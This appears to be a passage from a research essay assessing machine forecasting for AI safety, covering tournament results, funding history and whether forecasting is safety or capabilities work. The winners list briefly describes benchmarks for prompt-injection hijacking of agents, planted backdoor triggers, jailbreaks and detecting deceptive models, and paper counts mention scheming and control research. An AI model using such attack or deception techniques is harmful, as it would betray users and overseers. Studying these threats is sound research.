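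The generated questions in one half of the benchmark favour machines, as the institute acknowledges, because answering them mostly means looking up a long data series and calculating how often it rises. The market questions in the other half need more judgement, but forecasters can see the current market price and do well by copying it. *The Copier Line*, a critical analysis of these scores, found that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than the price they were shown and that none demonstrably beat it. An AI system could therefore match superforecasters on these questions while adding nothing to what traders already believed. Copying would not help a government asking about a secret negotiation or an obscure border dispute, because those questions would have no market price.

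Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, made a similar complaint. In *Not So Fast*, it argued that a system anchored to market prices will follow the market when it overreacts to news, whereas a disciplined human forecaster can leave a forecast unchanged. The company added that language models had not equalled its forecasters in work for clients, though it described the sample as small. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the criticism about copying market prices does not depend on it.

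### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus avoids both the outdated human baseline and the copying problem. Each season it gives new questions to bots and some of the same questions to ten professional forecasters, recruited for their strong records. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, 173 bots took part, and the professionals answered 99 of the 297 scored questions.

Bots earn a peer score, which compares each entrant with the others on the same question. Let p be the probability that an entrant gave to the outcome that actually occurred. The peer score is then

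100 × (ln p − the average of ln p over all other entrants).

A positive score means the entrant did better than the field. The tournament uses a "spot" version, which counts only the forecast standing at one set time. Rankings depend on the sum of scores over all questions, so a bot is at a disadvantage if it skips questions or gets lucky on only a few.

Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of the ten professionals. It chooses the bots by their results on questions the professionals did not answer, so that luck on the shared questions can't help a bot onto the team. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is 100 × ln(p for the bots / p for the professionals), where p is the probability a team gave to the actual outcome. Suppose the bots give an event a 70% chance and the professionals give it 80%.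 If it happens, the bots score −13. If it doesn't, they score +41, because they gave that outcome a 30% chance and the professionals gave it 20%.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bot team's average score for every season in which Metaculus made the comparison:

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
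| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means roughly that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots, for example 61% instead of 50%. At −1.25 the difference is about 1%. The bots made no visible progress for the first four seasons, and then almost the whole gap disappeared within a year.

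The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935), which doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. Metaculus made the same point about the spring result, whose 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 was consistent with a small but real human lead. The professionals did better on 64% of that season's questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins.

Individual bots are weaker than the team score suggests. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Wilson's combined team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. The typical bot is still clearly worse than a professional, and adding more typical bots to a team makes its combined forecast worse.

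The Metaculus Cup is a contest in which people and machines compete individually on about fifty questions. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. No AI had won the cup before that summer's contest, which ended in September with AI systems in the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

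The cup is weaker evidence than the team comparison, because fifty questions leave a lot to luck and the winner is the luckiest of many good entrants. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compared such results to exhibition matches. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but by August 2026 he had changed his mind. He works with Preseen, so he isn't neutral, but his account of how its agent succeeds is plausible. For one cup question, the agent read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He thinks human judgement partly makes up for research that people don't have time to do.

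Top human forecasters in these contests now use AI to find information and check their analysis. In an experiment with 991 people, an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, improved human accuracy by 24% to 28%. A tie in 2026 is therefore between bots and people who can use AI, which makes the bots' progress more impressive. It also means that nobody has a clean measurement of unaided human skill to compare the bots with.

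### Short horizons and easy questions

Every question in the spring 2026 tournament resolved by the end of May, so the longest forecasts covered less than five months. The goal in the 2021 agenda was forecasts months or years ahead. Long forecasts are hard to test live because a five-year forecast made by a 2026 model can't be scored until 2031, when the model will be obsolete. Testing on past events is also hard, because a fair five-year test would need a model trained on nothing from the last five years, and such models are far weaker than current ones.

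Easy questions can also hide differences in skill, so a tournament full of near-certainties will make a mediocre forecaster look almost as good as an excellent one. If an event's true chance is q, forecasting p instead raises the expected Brier score, where lower is better, by (p − q)². Saying 8% when the true chance is 3% adds only 0.0025, while saying 30% when it is 50% adds 0.04, sixteen times as much.

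Easier questions could explain part of the narrowing in the Metaculus results. The 95% confidence interval for the bots' score shrank from about 17 points wide in the second quarter of 2025 to 7 points in spring 2026, although the number of shared questions barely changed, from 93 to 99. The two teams' forecasts must therefore have become much more alike. This could have happened because the bots learned to forecast like experts or because easier questions left less room for disagreement. The improvement on ForecastBench, where the institute corrects for difficulty, suggests most of the narrowing is real.

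### Wars, policies and AI itself

Machines' ability to forecast rare catastrophes is almost untested. Metaculus includes questions about pandemics and nuclear risks, but disasters are too rare for one season's questions to show which forecasters judge them well. Capping forecasts, so that they stay away from 0% and 100%, makes this worse. Among the autumn 2025 prize winners, those who capped their forecasts tended to score higher, because one confident mistake can wipe out a season's gains under a logarithmic score. But if a forecaster never goes below 2%, a leader can't use its forecasts to distinguish a 1% chance of war from a 0.01% chance.

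AI systems are also weak at forecasting what a policy would do. Alexander, who interviewed staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand the format. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind superforecasters. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts as a feature.

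Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. Governments send peacekeepers mainly to places that are already tense, so war can be more likely in countries that receive them even if they reduce the risk everywhere. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of war in a tense country at 50% with peacekeepers and 60% without, and in a calm country at 5% with them and 6% without. If 80% of the countries that receive peacekeepers are tense, but only 10% of the others are, the overall risk is 41% in countries with peacekeepers and 11% in countries without. A minister who saw only the overall figures might conclude that peacekeepers cause wars.

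An AI forecaster can deal with this by splitting a question into many cases and comparing similar ones. Ten yes-or-no background factors give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. At least one company tries something similar, though Alexander knew of no study of how well it works. In the real world, nobody can see what would have happened under the other policy. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on. They can then compare the forecast with the true causal effect, but only in a world far simpler than the one governments deal with.

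Both human and machine forecasters have had particular trouble predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best of them gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, according to Alexander. In September, OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, Live Science reported. A single 5% event is weak evidence of bad forecasting, but Alexander says that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Some experts he spoke to disputed that there was a problem. If he is right, forecasters are least reliable on AI progress, the subject that people working on AI safety most want them to predict.

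### Who closed the gap

Few of the people who closed the gap were safety researchers. After Autocast, the agenda's authors did less of the work than start-ups such as Cassi, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, while Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute supplied the questions and the scoring. Academics and hobbyists also contributed. A group at the Max Planck Society trained an open model called OpenForecaster, and Metaculus reports that hobbyists have often placed in the top five of its bot tournaments.

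Hobbyists can compete because most of a bot's skill comes from the underlying language model, which they can pay to use. In the early seasons, a bot with one short prompt could win if it used the newest model. Metaculus's own simple bot came first in early 2025 using OpenAI's o1 and second in the following quarter using o3. A good prompt could not make an older model forecast as well as a new one, and prompts that told models to use Bayesian reasoning did worse than average.

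By autumn 2025, nearly all bot makers were using a frontier model, and Metaculus's *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* found that the scaffold around the model had become much more important. The five best systems beat a plain bot using the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. In spring 2026, none of Metaculus's simple bots reached the top ten.

Metaculus estimates that better general models add about 0.9 points a month. Over the nine months between the 2025 and 2026 comparisons, this would account for about 8 of the 19 points the bots gained on the professionals. Better scaffolds could explain most of the rest, though the 2025 score was uncertain by almost 9 points in either direction. The two effects are also hard to separate, because a scaffold that searches repeatedly and checks its own work needs a model good enough to do both. Alexander puts ordinary chatbots only about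 six months behind the specialised forecasters, so any general model may soon be able to do much of what the start-ups' systems do.

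## How much research, prize money and funding did the area attract?

Forecasting received a lot of money, some of it from donors who also pay for safety research. Nobody has directly counted work on improved epistemics, but the counts that exist show very little of it under the name of AI safety. Safety researchers also played only a small part in machine forecasting, which can make it look as if they ignored the epistemics proposal and worked on robustness and monitoring instead.

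### Counts of papers

The most detailed count comes from Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, which covers 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. Its purpose was to find out whether safety researchers study harm to Black communities, but it also sorts safety papers by topic. A language model read each title and abstract, picked out 2,182 papers on AI safety and gave each one a main topic. Six of the topics show the range:

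| Main topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 761 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 |
| Alignment training | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 |
| Monitoring | 18 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 6 |

At face value, adversarial robustness had 21 times as many papers as strategy and forecasting, and monitoring had three times as many. Possibly none of the six strategy and forecasting papers resembles Autocast. Silva lists the topic under technical governance and policy, which suggests the papers are more about how AI will develop than about tools for predicting world events.

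These figures undercount robustness and monitoring as the 2021 agenda defines them, and by its definitions both areas would be further ahead. Silva counted only work on highly capable systems, such as large language models. Papers on the robustness of ordinary image-recognition models, or on estimating a model's uncertainty, went into a separate reliability class, although the agenda treats both topics as safety. An earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller used a broad definition of safety like the agenda's. Silva's collection includes 1,882 of the papers they classed as safety, and Silva's model put 27% of these under safety and 31% under reliability. The agenda also counts finding hidden triggers as monitoring, so some of the interpretability and red-teaming papers would belong there.

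The count probably misses work on epistemics too. Abstracts of papers about better forecasters often don't mention AI safety, so the model would have classified them as general machine learning. Silva also left out workshop papers and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a dataset such as Autocast would normally appear. Adding ten missed papers to the six counted would bring the category almost level with monitoring, though adversarial robustness would still have about eight times as many.

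A low number of conference papers is also a poor guide to how seriously researchers take a topic. Silva found 14 papers on scheming and deception by AI models, two on control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy model can do) and one on biological risks. Safety organisations worry about all three, and much of the work on them appears in company reports and preprints, which Silva did not collect.

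*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found 31 on human feedback, 19 on interpretability, 10 on robustness and none on epistemics. However, it excluded systemic safety, the category that includes epistemics, so the zero doesn't show whether the companies published any epistemics research. It also could not count unpublished work, and a company that built a good forecaster might prefer to keep it private.

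*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers work on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and includes 438 academic and 255 corporate papers on safety and reliability. The corporate papers were mostly about alignment and testing models. Policy and governance, which might include research on how institutions make decisions, was consistently a low priority for companies. So they also neglected the subjects closest to epistemics, though the count has no separate figure for papers on forecasting.

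### Prizes announced and prizes paid

The agenda's own publicity did not promote epistemics at first. In October 2021, Hendrycks introduced the new paper to ML researchers in *Unsolved ML safety problems*, which previewed what he called a subset of its directions: robustness, monitoring and alignment. He left out the whole fourth area, which also included cybersecurity, so the omission doesn't show that he doubted epistemics in particular. But anyone who read only the article would not have known that the paper proposed work on epistemics.

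Less than a year later, on 14 September 2022, a forecasting competition called Autocast opened with $625,000 in advertised prizes. It used the dataset of the same name and ran until 17 April 2023. The prize money was more than the Center for AI Safety offered in either of its two benchmark contests, each of which covered several areas of safety, so the people behind the agenda took forecasting seriously.

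The prize money was not guaranteed. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with the Future Fund, a charity financed by FTX's founders that had given generously to AI safety. On the competition's forum, *Source of funding* (hrosspet, 2022) asked whether the prizes depended on FTX, since this affected the risk of entering and possibly winning. The organisers replied in January 2023 that they were waiting for a decision from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety research. If Open Philanthropy could not pay, the Center for AI Safety would cover a $125,000 round, a fifth of the advertised total. They added that Open Philanthropy might want to turn the contest into an official competition at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main ML conferences.

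The organisers do not appear to have announced any winners or payments after that. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* page lists two contests from 2022 among its past projects, one for detecting hidden triggers in models and one for adversarial robustness, but not Autocast. Such lists are often incomplete, so entrants may still have been paid. The largest sum anyone is known to have guaranteed is $125,000, and it is unknown how much of it the entrants received.

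Another contest, for ideas for safety benchmarks, failed at about the same time. The Center for AI Safety offered between $50,000 and $100,000 for each good idea, and between $100,000 and $500,000 in total, with money from a Future Fund programme. Entrants had until August 2023 to submit a short write-up and did not need a finished dataset. When a reader asked why the contest's website was down, another, who had no part in the decision, replied that the competition had been cancelled and that its funding had probably been cut.

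The collapse of FTX probably hurt epistemics more than the other areas, because Autocast seems to have been the only contest for the epistemics proposal, while robustness researchers had other contests and an established place at conferences. The cancelled contest invited ideas in four research categories, so its cancellation doesn't show that anyone singled out epistemics.

The Center for AI Safety tried again with SafeBench, which opened on 25 March 2024 and closed eleven months later. This time Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds scientific research, provided the money, and the Center did award the $250,000, in three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. The Center kept the category names robustness, monitoring and alignment but called the fourth "Safety Applications", which it defined as "using ML to address broader risks related to how ML systems are handled".

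A forecasting tool for officials could have fitted that definition, but it would have been harder to enter because the rules required benchmarks to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities". Forecasting scores tend to rise when the underlying language model improves, so a contestant would have had to explain which part of the score measured safety. Autocast was ineligible because it came out before the contest opened.

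The Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, a newsletter issue from April 2025, reports nearly one hundred submissions and describes the eight winners. None concerned forecasting or group decisions:

- AgentDojo tests whether attackers can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the data it reads.
- BackdoorLLM tests ways of planting hidden triggers in language models.
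- JailBreakV uses text and images to try to get around a model's safeguards.
- Poser contains 324 pairs of models, one consistently aligned and one deceptive, and asks researchers to tell them apart by looking inside.
- The Situational Awareness Dataset asks models over 13,000 questions about themselves and their circumstances.
- BioLP-bench checks whether a model can find and correct errors in laboratory protocols.
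- Cybench contains forty professional-level tasks from hacking contests.
- CVE-Bench tests whether AI agents can exploit forty critical flaws in web applications.

The last two won a total of $70,000, so cybersecurity, the other half of the agenda's fourth area, did well. But both measure a property of a model, its ability to break into computers, whereas the 2021 agenda called for tools that help defenders. Anthropic and the American and British government institutes for AI safety have used Cybench to evaluate new models.

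The newsletter doesn't describe the roughly ninety losing entries, so it doesn't show how much interest there was in forecasting. Perhaps nobody submitted a forecasting benchmark, or perhaps several people did and the judges, who included Hendrycks, preferred other work.

### Calls for proposals

Prizes are small compared with research grants, and calls for grant proposals show what funders will pay for. In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a programme offering $20 million in grants over two years. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. The call's opening paragraph defines the goal almost entirely in terms of two of the agenda's areas, robustness to extreme events and human monitoring for unsafe behaviour.

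Forecasting tools had little chance under the call's rules. Each applicant had to identify the learned parts of a system, state precisely what it would mean for the whole system to be safe, and test whether it was. Those requirements work for a self-driving car but are much harder to apply to a forecasting tool for a foreign ministry, where the ministry's decision is what might go wrong. NSF also refused proposals that would improve safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, described this as excluding work with high capabilities externalities, meaning work that also makes AI systems more capable in general.

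NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. The projects include a monitor that can intervene when a robot is about to do something unsafe, stress tests for self-driving software, and methods for keeping power systems safe during rare events. None deals with forecasting world events or with the judgement of institutions. NSF's call excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, one of the agenda's main robustness problems.

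Three years later, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) set out Schmidt Sciences' priorities for technical research, again with no section on tools for better judgement. It uses "forecasting" to mean predicting when an AI system will become misaligned or fail. Its closest match to the 2021 proposal is a single question about preserving human agency, with a suggestion to measure how much better a person does when working with an AI system.

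Schmidt Sciences also lists "epistemic integrity" among the topics it will not fund under this call. Its examples are watermarking and content authenticity, which help people check where a text or picture came from, so the exclusion is probably not a rejection of improved epistemics in general. The call also excludes AI policy, routine searches for jailbreaks, and projects purely about interpretability, for which Schmidt Sciences has a separate programme. A topic's exclusion from one call is weak evidence that the funder thinks little of it.

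### "Systemic safety" in a second sense

In 2024 the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, announced its *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*. To someone searching for grants in "systemic safety", the programme looks like a success for the agenda. According to Say's *AI Safety Institute pledges £8.5 million for research projects*, the institute planned to start with about twenty projects of up to £200,000 each.

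The AI Security Institute used the term "systemic safety" differently from the 2021 agenda. The agenda meant using machine learning to reduce dangers in the setting where people run AI, and in 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika still gave "poor epistemics" as one of their two examples of such dangers. The British institute's programme aims to protect society's systems, such as hospitals, courts and financial markets, from the effects of AI. Its *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* describes the aim as dealing with broader risks to society, beyond the capabilities of individual models.

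The difference affects which projects qualify. A study of how insurers should price the risk of AI accidents fits the British programme even if it uses no machine learning. A system that forecasts nuclear crises is close to the centre of the 2021 proposal, but it fits the British programme poorly unless AI contributes to the crisis.

Some projects would fit both. The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* includes AI that detects cyberattacks or identifies new pathogens early, and AI that could support public deliberation. It also includes research into what AI researchers can learn from the simulations and scenario analysis used in climate science and epidemiology. But it proposes no tool for forecasting world events or advising leaders. The examples describe what the institute hoped to receive, not the projects it funded, so they can't show how much of the £8.5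 million went to anything like improved epistemics. Counting the whole sum as money for the 2021 agenda's fourth area would certainly be wrong.

Delaney and colleagues noticed the two meanings in 2024. They defined systemic safety in the British way, as work on the contexts in which AI systems operate, and added that the 2021 paper focuses particularly on using ML for this purpose.

### Forecasting money under other headings

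The main evidence against the claim that the area was neglected comes from funders who did not use the agenda's vocabulary. Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus $532,400, more than twice the SafeBench prize fund, for its tournaments between language models and human forecasters. The grant came from a call for benchmarks of AI agents on consequential real-world tasks, which Open Philanthropy files under risks from advanced AI. A search for grants in "systemic safety" or "epistemics" would miss it, although it paid for something very close to the test of machine forecasters that the 2021 agenda called for.

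In July 2024, a little over a year after the Autocast competition ended, Metaculus opened the first of four quarterly tournaments for forecasting bots, each with $30,000 in prizes. The $120,000 total is far below the prize money advertised for Autocast. OpenAI and Anthropic let entrants use their models for free.

After changing its name from Open Philanthropy in 2025, Coefficient Giving came closer to the 2021 proposal than any other funder had. Its request for proposals, "AI for Forecasting and Sound Reasoning", offered about $8 million to $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. The total is roughly what NSF planned to spend on its safety programme in a year.

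Half of the call was for AI forecasters and tools that make forecasts easier to use, for example by breaking a vague question into parts a forecaster can answer or by writing out the reasons for a probability. The other half was for tools such as fact-checkers and programs that look for errors in an argument, and for tests of whether a model flatters its users or contradicts itself. The intended users included lawmakers, senior officials and AI company executives, who might soon have to make decisions about AI under severe time pressure. This reasoning is close to the 2021 argument, though Coefficient Giving expected only a minority of projects to deal directly with global catastrophes.

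Applications to the programme closed in early February 2026. Later that month, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of the proposals than planned. The fund has been inactive since 30 March 2026. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Because these grants have moved, spending on forecasting within AI budgets may appear to rise in 2026 even if total spending on forecasting falls.

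The full budget for the call would also have been a small share of the donor's giving. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so even $10 million would be less than 1% of a year's giving.

The largest funding estimate is nearly $100 million, for spending on forecasting by the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. It comes from *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who was once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold. The post attributes tens of millions to the Forecasting Research Institute and millions a year to Metaculus. It also lists Good Judgment, several smaller organisations, and tools such as Squiggle, a programming language for estimates. Its main complaint is that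 the money has produced few demonstrably better decisions.

The $100 million is a rough figure, since the post names recipients but doesn't itemise the grants. The total includes investments in companies as well as donations, and it covers forecasting of every kind. Much of the money went to platforms and tournaments for human forecasters rather than to the machine forecasting that the 2021 agenda proposed.

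In a reply to the post, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute said that most of the institute's share went either to forecasts about AI, such as a panel of experts who regularly predict AI progress, or to automating forecasting, as with ForecastBench. The chief executive did not say how the money was divided between the two. Only the second clearly belongs to the 2021 proposal, because a panel of human experts may help governments prepare for AI but doesn't use machine learning to improve anyone's judgement. The chief executive also argued that "AI measurement" should have its own place among AI grants, next to technical safety research and governance. One commenter suggested treating the institute's kind of forecasting as a branch of AI safety.

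Headcounts are also inconclusive. When Metaculus surveyed bot makers after its autumn 2025 tournament, 39 developers replied, 29 of them prize winners. That is a respectable number for a narrow speciality, but it leaves out developers who did not reply, and many bot makers are hobbyists who would not call themselves safety researchers. There is no comparable survey of people who work on robustness or monitoring.

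### The part that was neglected

The claim is strongest for robustness. In conferences, contests and grant programmes explicitly about AI safety, work on epistemics was far rarer than work on robustness, and no plausible correction to Silva's figures would close that gap. For monitoring, the published difference is only 18 papers to six. The claim is probably still right there, but only because the agenda's definition of monitoring includes so much work that Silva put in other categories.

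The claim is wrong if it refers to funding for forecasting in general. Even if the critic's estimate is double the true figure, donors spent more on forecasting than NSF planned to spend on its entire safety programme. It is unclear whether forecasting received more than robustness, because companies and universities also fund robustness from ordinary research budgets that nobody has added up.

The agenda's second tool, an adviser that raises questions a leader has missed, attracted much less support than the forecaster. Forecasting already had platforms, tournaments and wealthy supporters before 2021, and work on machine forecasters could draw on all of them. The adviser had no contest and no established group of donors. Almost the only offers of funding for it were the "sound reasoning" half of Coefficient Giving's call and a few newer fellowships for epistemic tools.

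## Is work on forecasting safety research or capabilities research?

Training a model to forecast better is mostly capabilities research by the standard that the epistemics proposal's promoters set in 2022. Using existing models to help officials make decisions has a stronger claim to be safety research, as does correcting forecasting errors that grow as models become more capable.

### The 2022 rule

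Hendrycks and Mazeika set that standard in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They say that safety research should improve safety more than ordinary progress would have by default, and that more cautious researchers should try not to raise general capabilities at all. General capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. Raising them can make a system safer, because it makes fewer mistakes, or more dangerous, because an attacker can do more with it. A better score on a safety test therefore proves little if general capabilities rose at the same time.

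To apply the rule, researchers measure how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it improves an indicator of general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

The worked example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those a model learned from. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted ordinary ImageNet models by their accuracy and by how well they detect anomalies. More accurate models usually detect them better, so the trend line rises, showing how much safety comes with general progress. Suppose ten more points of accuracy normally come with five more points of detection. A new model that gains ten and five has only moved along the line. A method that adds five points of detection without changing accuracy lifts the model above the line. The rule counts that gain as safety progress, and the plot shows that such gains are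 possible.

Anomaly detection passes the test even though it is correlated with accuracy, so a correlation between forecasting and general ability would not settle whether forecasting passes. Researchers would also need to know whether a method can improve a model's forecasting beyond the level expected from its general ability.

### A forecaster on the x-risk sheet

The same paper includes a questionnaire, the x-risk sheet, for researchers to judge their own work. Questions 9 to 14 cover the balance between safety and capabilities. Two require written answers, and the other four have boxes, where a tick counts against the work.

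Some start-ups now build forecasters by giving a language model extra training on past forecasting questions and connecting it to a news search.

**Question 9** is how the work improves safety more than general ability. The developer could answer, as Hendrycks and a co-author did in their 2022 post, that much of the work in this area is engineering and does not influence the underlying models. That fairly describes the news search, but the extra training changes the model itself.

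**Question 10** is about how the work could hasten general capabilities or existential risks. It could do so in several ways. For instance, training a model to foresee consequences might make it better at planning, and an AI company could use the forecaster to guess which of its experiments will succeed.

Question 11 is whether the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study. In 2022 the box could be left unchecked, since Hendrycks and his co-author could write that few people cared about superforecasting, "let alone ML for forecasting". Leaving it unchecked is hard to justify now. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger of the ForecastBench team call forecasting "a valuable proxy for general intelligence". Models from xAI and Google DeepMind are near the top of the rankings on ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions.

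**Question 12** is whether the work helps with any of a list of general goals, including prediction, reasoning, planning, research and models that use the internet. The forecaster does most of these, so this is the clearest box to tick. The list covers much of machine learning, but not all of it. Hendrycks and Mazeika left the box empty for outlier exposure, a method that trains anomaly detectors on varied examples of unusual inputs, because it had contributed little to other areas.

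Question 13 asks whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill in people. Hendrycks thinks the evidence shows that neither does, so the box stays unchecked.

Question 14 is whether the safety benefit comes with, or results from, progress in other capabilities. For forecasting, it does, because the easiest way to improve the forecaster is to replace its language model with a stronger one.

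That makes three ticks out of four. According to the sheet, no single answer is decisive, but the 2022 post is stricter about this area and says people should discourage the work if it appears to feed into general capabilities.

### Prediction and intelligence

The post also lists the main objection to the epistemics proposal, which is that "the essence of intelligence is prediction", an idea associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. An agent that can foresee the results of its actions can plan, and a language model learns most of what it knows by predicting the next piece of text. If prediction and intelligence are the same thing, improving one necessarily improves the other.

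This uses "prediction" in a very broad sense. Predicting text draws on everything people write about, while predicting whether two countries will sign a ceasefire is a narrow task. A forecasting model might get better at that task by using base rates more carefully, which would not improve its mathematical ability.

Hendrycks and his co-author reply that forecasting ability and IQ "are not strongly related", and that even clever people find exceptional forecasting hard to learn. Recent results give this some support. By late 2026, AI had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, yet the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best forecasting systems were only about as good as superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* disputes that they are even that good, giving superforecasters 80.3 on questions from prediction markets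 and the best AI entrant 75.8, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. But chance limits how well anyone can forecast, so even a small lead over people may reflect a large difference in ability.

The comparison with IQ is also weak because people who enter forecasting tournaments are mostly well educated, so their IQs probably vary little. A trait that varies little within a group can't explain much of the difference in its members' results. Language models vary far more than tournament forecasters do, so general ability could explain more of the difference in how well they forecast.

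The 2022 post distinguishes how much general progress would help forecasting from how much progress in forecasting would help general ability. Safety researchers who build forecasters are wasting their time if general progress brings good forecasts anyway, and they may be doing harm if better forecasting raises general ability. The IQ evidence is also relevant only to the first concern, and provides almost no evidence about the second. To measure the harm, a developer would have to test a model on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics and programming, before and after training it to forecast.

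### The correlation test

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, offered a way to measure how far a safety score simply follows general ability. Hendrycks was among the authors. Their title is a name for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety, and their method has three steps:

1. They collect the scores of many language models on ordinary capability tests, such as school mathematics and medical exams, and put every test on the same scale.
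2. They find the one weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. Each model's value on it is its capabilities score. For 26 chat models, this single number captured about 71% of the variation across twelve tests.
3. They rank the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and calculate how well the two rankings agree.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. With n models and no ties, it is

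ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on general ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and exactly reversed rankings give −1.

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined correlated strongly with general ability. Tests of resistance to jailbreaks had low (below 0.4) or negative correlations with it. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to repeat the user's preferred answer, was worse in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67.

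They did not test forecasts of world events, but two other studies allow a rough comparison. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, compared 17 models' Brier scores with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models to forecast how simulated games of Freeciv, a strategy game, would unfold. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests. In the table, a positive number means that more capable models did better.

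| Score | Compared with | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests, average pair | Each other | 0.675 | Ren and colleagues |
| Yes-or-no forecasts of real events (Brier score) | Chatbot Arena rating | 0.68 | Karger and colleagues |
| Yes-or-no forecasts in the game (Brier score) | Epoch index | 0.45 | Merrill and colleagues |
| Forecasts of amounts in the game, furthest ahead | Epoch index | −0.42 | Merrill and colleagues |
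| Brier score on exam questions | Exam accuracy | 0.955 | Ren and colleagues |
| Calibration error on exam questions | Exam accuracy | 0.20 | Ren and colleagues |

On real events, forecasting scores tracked general ability about as closely as capability tests track one another. The comparison is loose because Karger and colleagues used a different kind of correlation and a single rating instead of a capabilities score. Still, their correlation of 0.68 is far above the threshold of 0.4, so the usual forecasting score fails the test that Hendrycks helped to design.

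Progress over time supports the same conclusion. Bastani and colleagues keep a separate ranking for models with no extra training or tools. When these models could not see market prices, the best Brier score on market questions improved by 0.036 a year, compared with 0.015 in the ranking where models could see them. Several models in the ranking with visible prices had copied the price, which hid how quickly forecasting improves by default. GPT-4.5's forecasts, for example, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market price.

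The last two rows of the table suggest a way to separate calibration from general ability. A Brier score is the sum of calibration error and what Ren and colleagues call refinement. Refinement is the average of p × (1 − p) over all forecasts, where p is the share of events that happened among those given the same probability. On exam questions, calibration error was barely correlated with general ability, and Ren and colleagues recommend measuring it on its own.

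That would leave out most of what a user wants from a forecasting tool. Of the two perfectly calibrated rain forecasters compared earlier, the one who said 30% every morning has a refinement term of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The one who said 75% on four of the ten mornings and 0% on the rest has 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.075. They differ only in refinement, which reflects how much each knows about the weather. A minister can use calibration to judge how far to trust a forecast, but the knowledge that makes the forecast worth reading is harder to separate from general ability.

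### Where stronger models do worse

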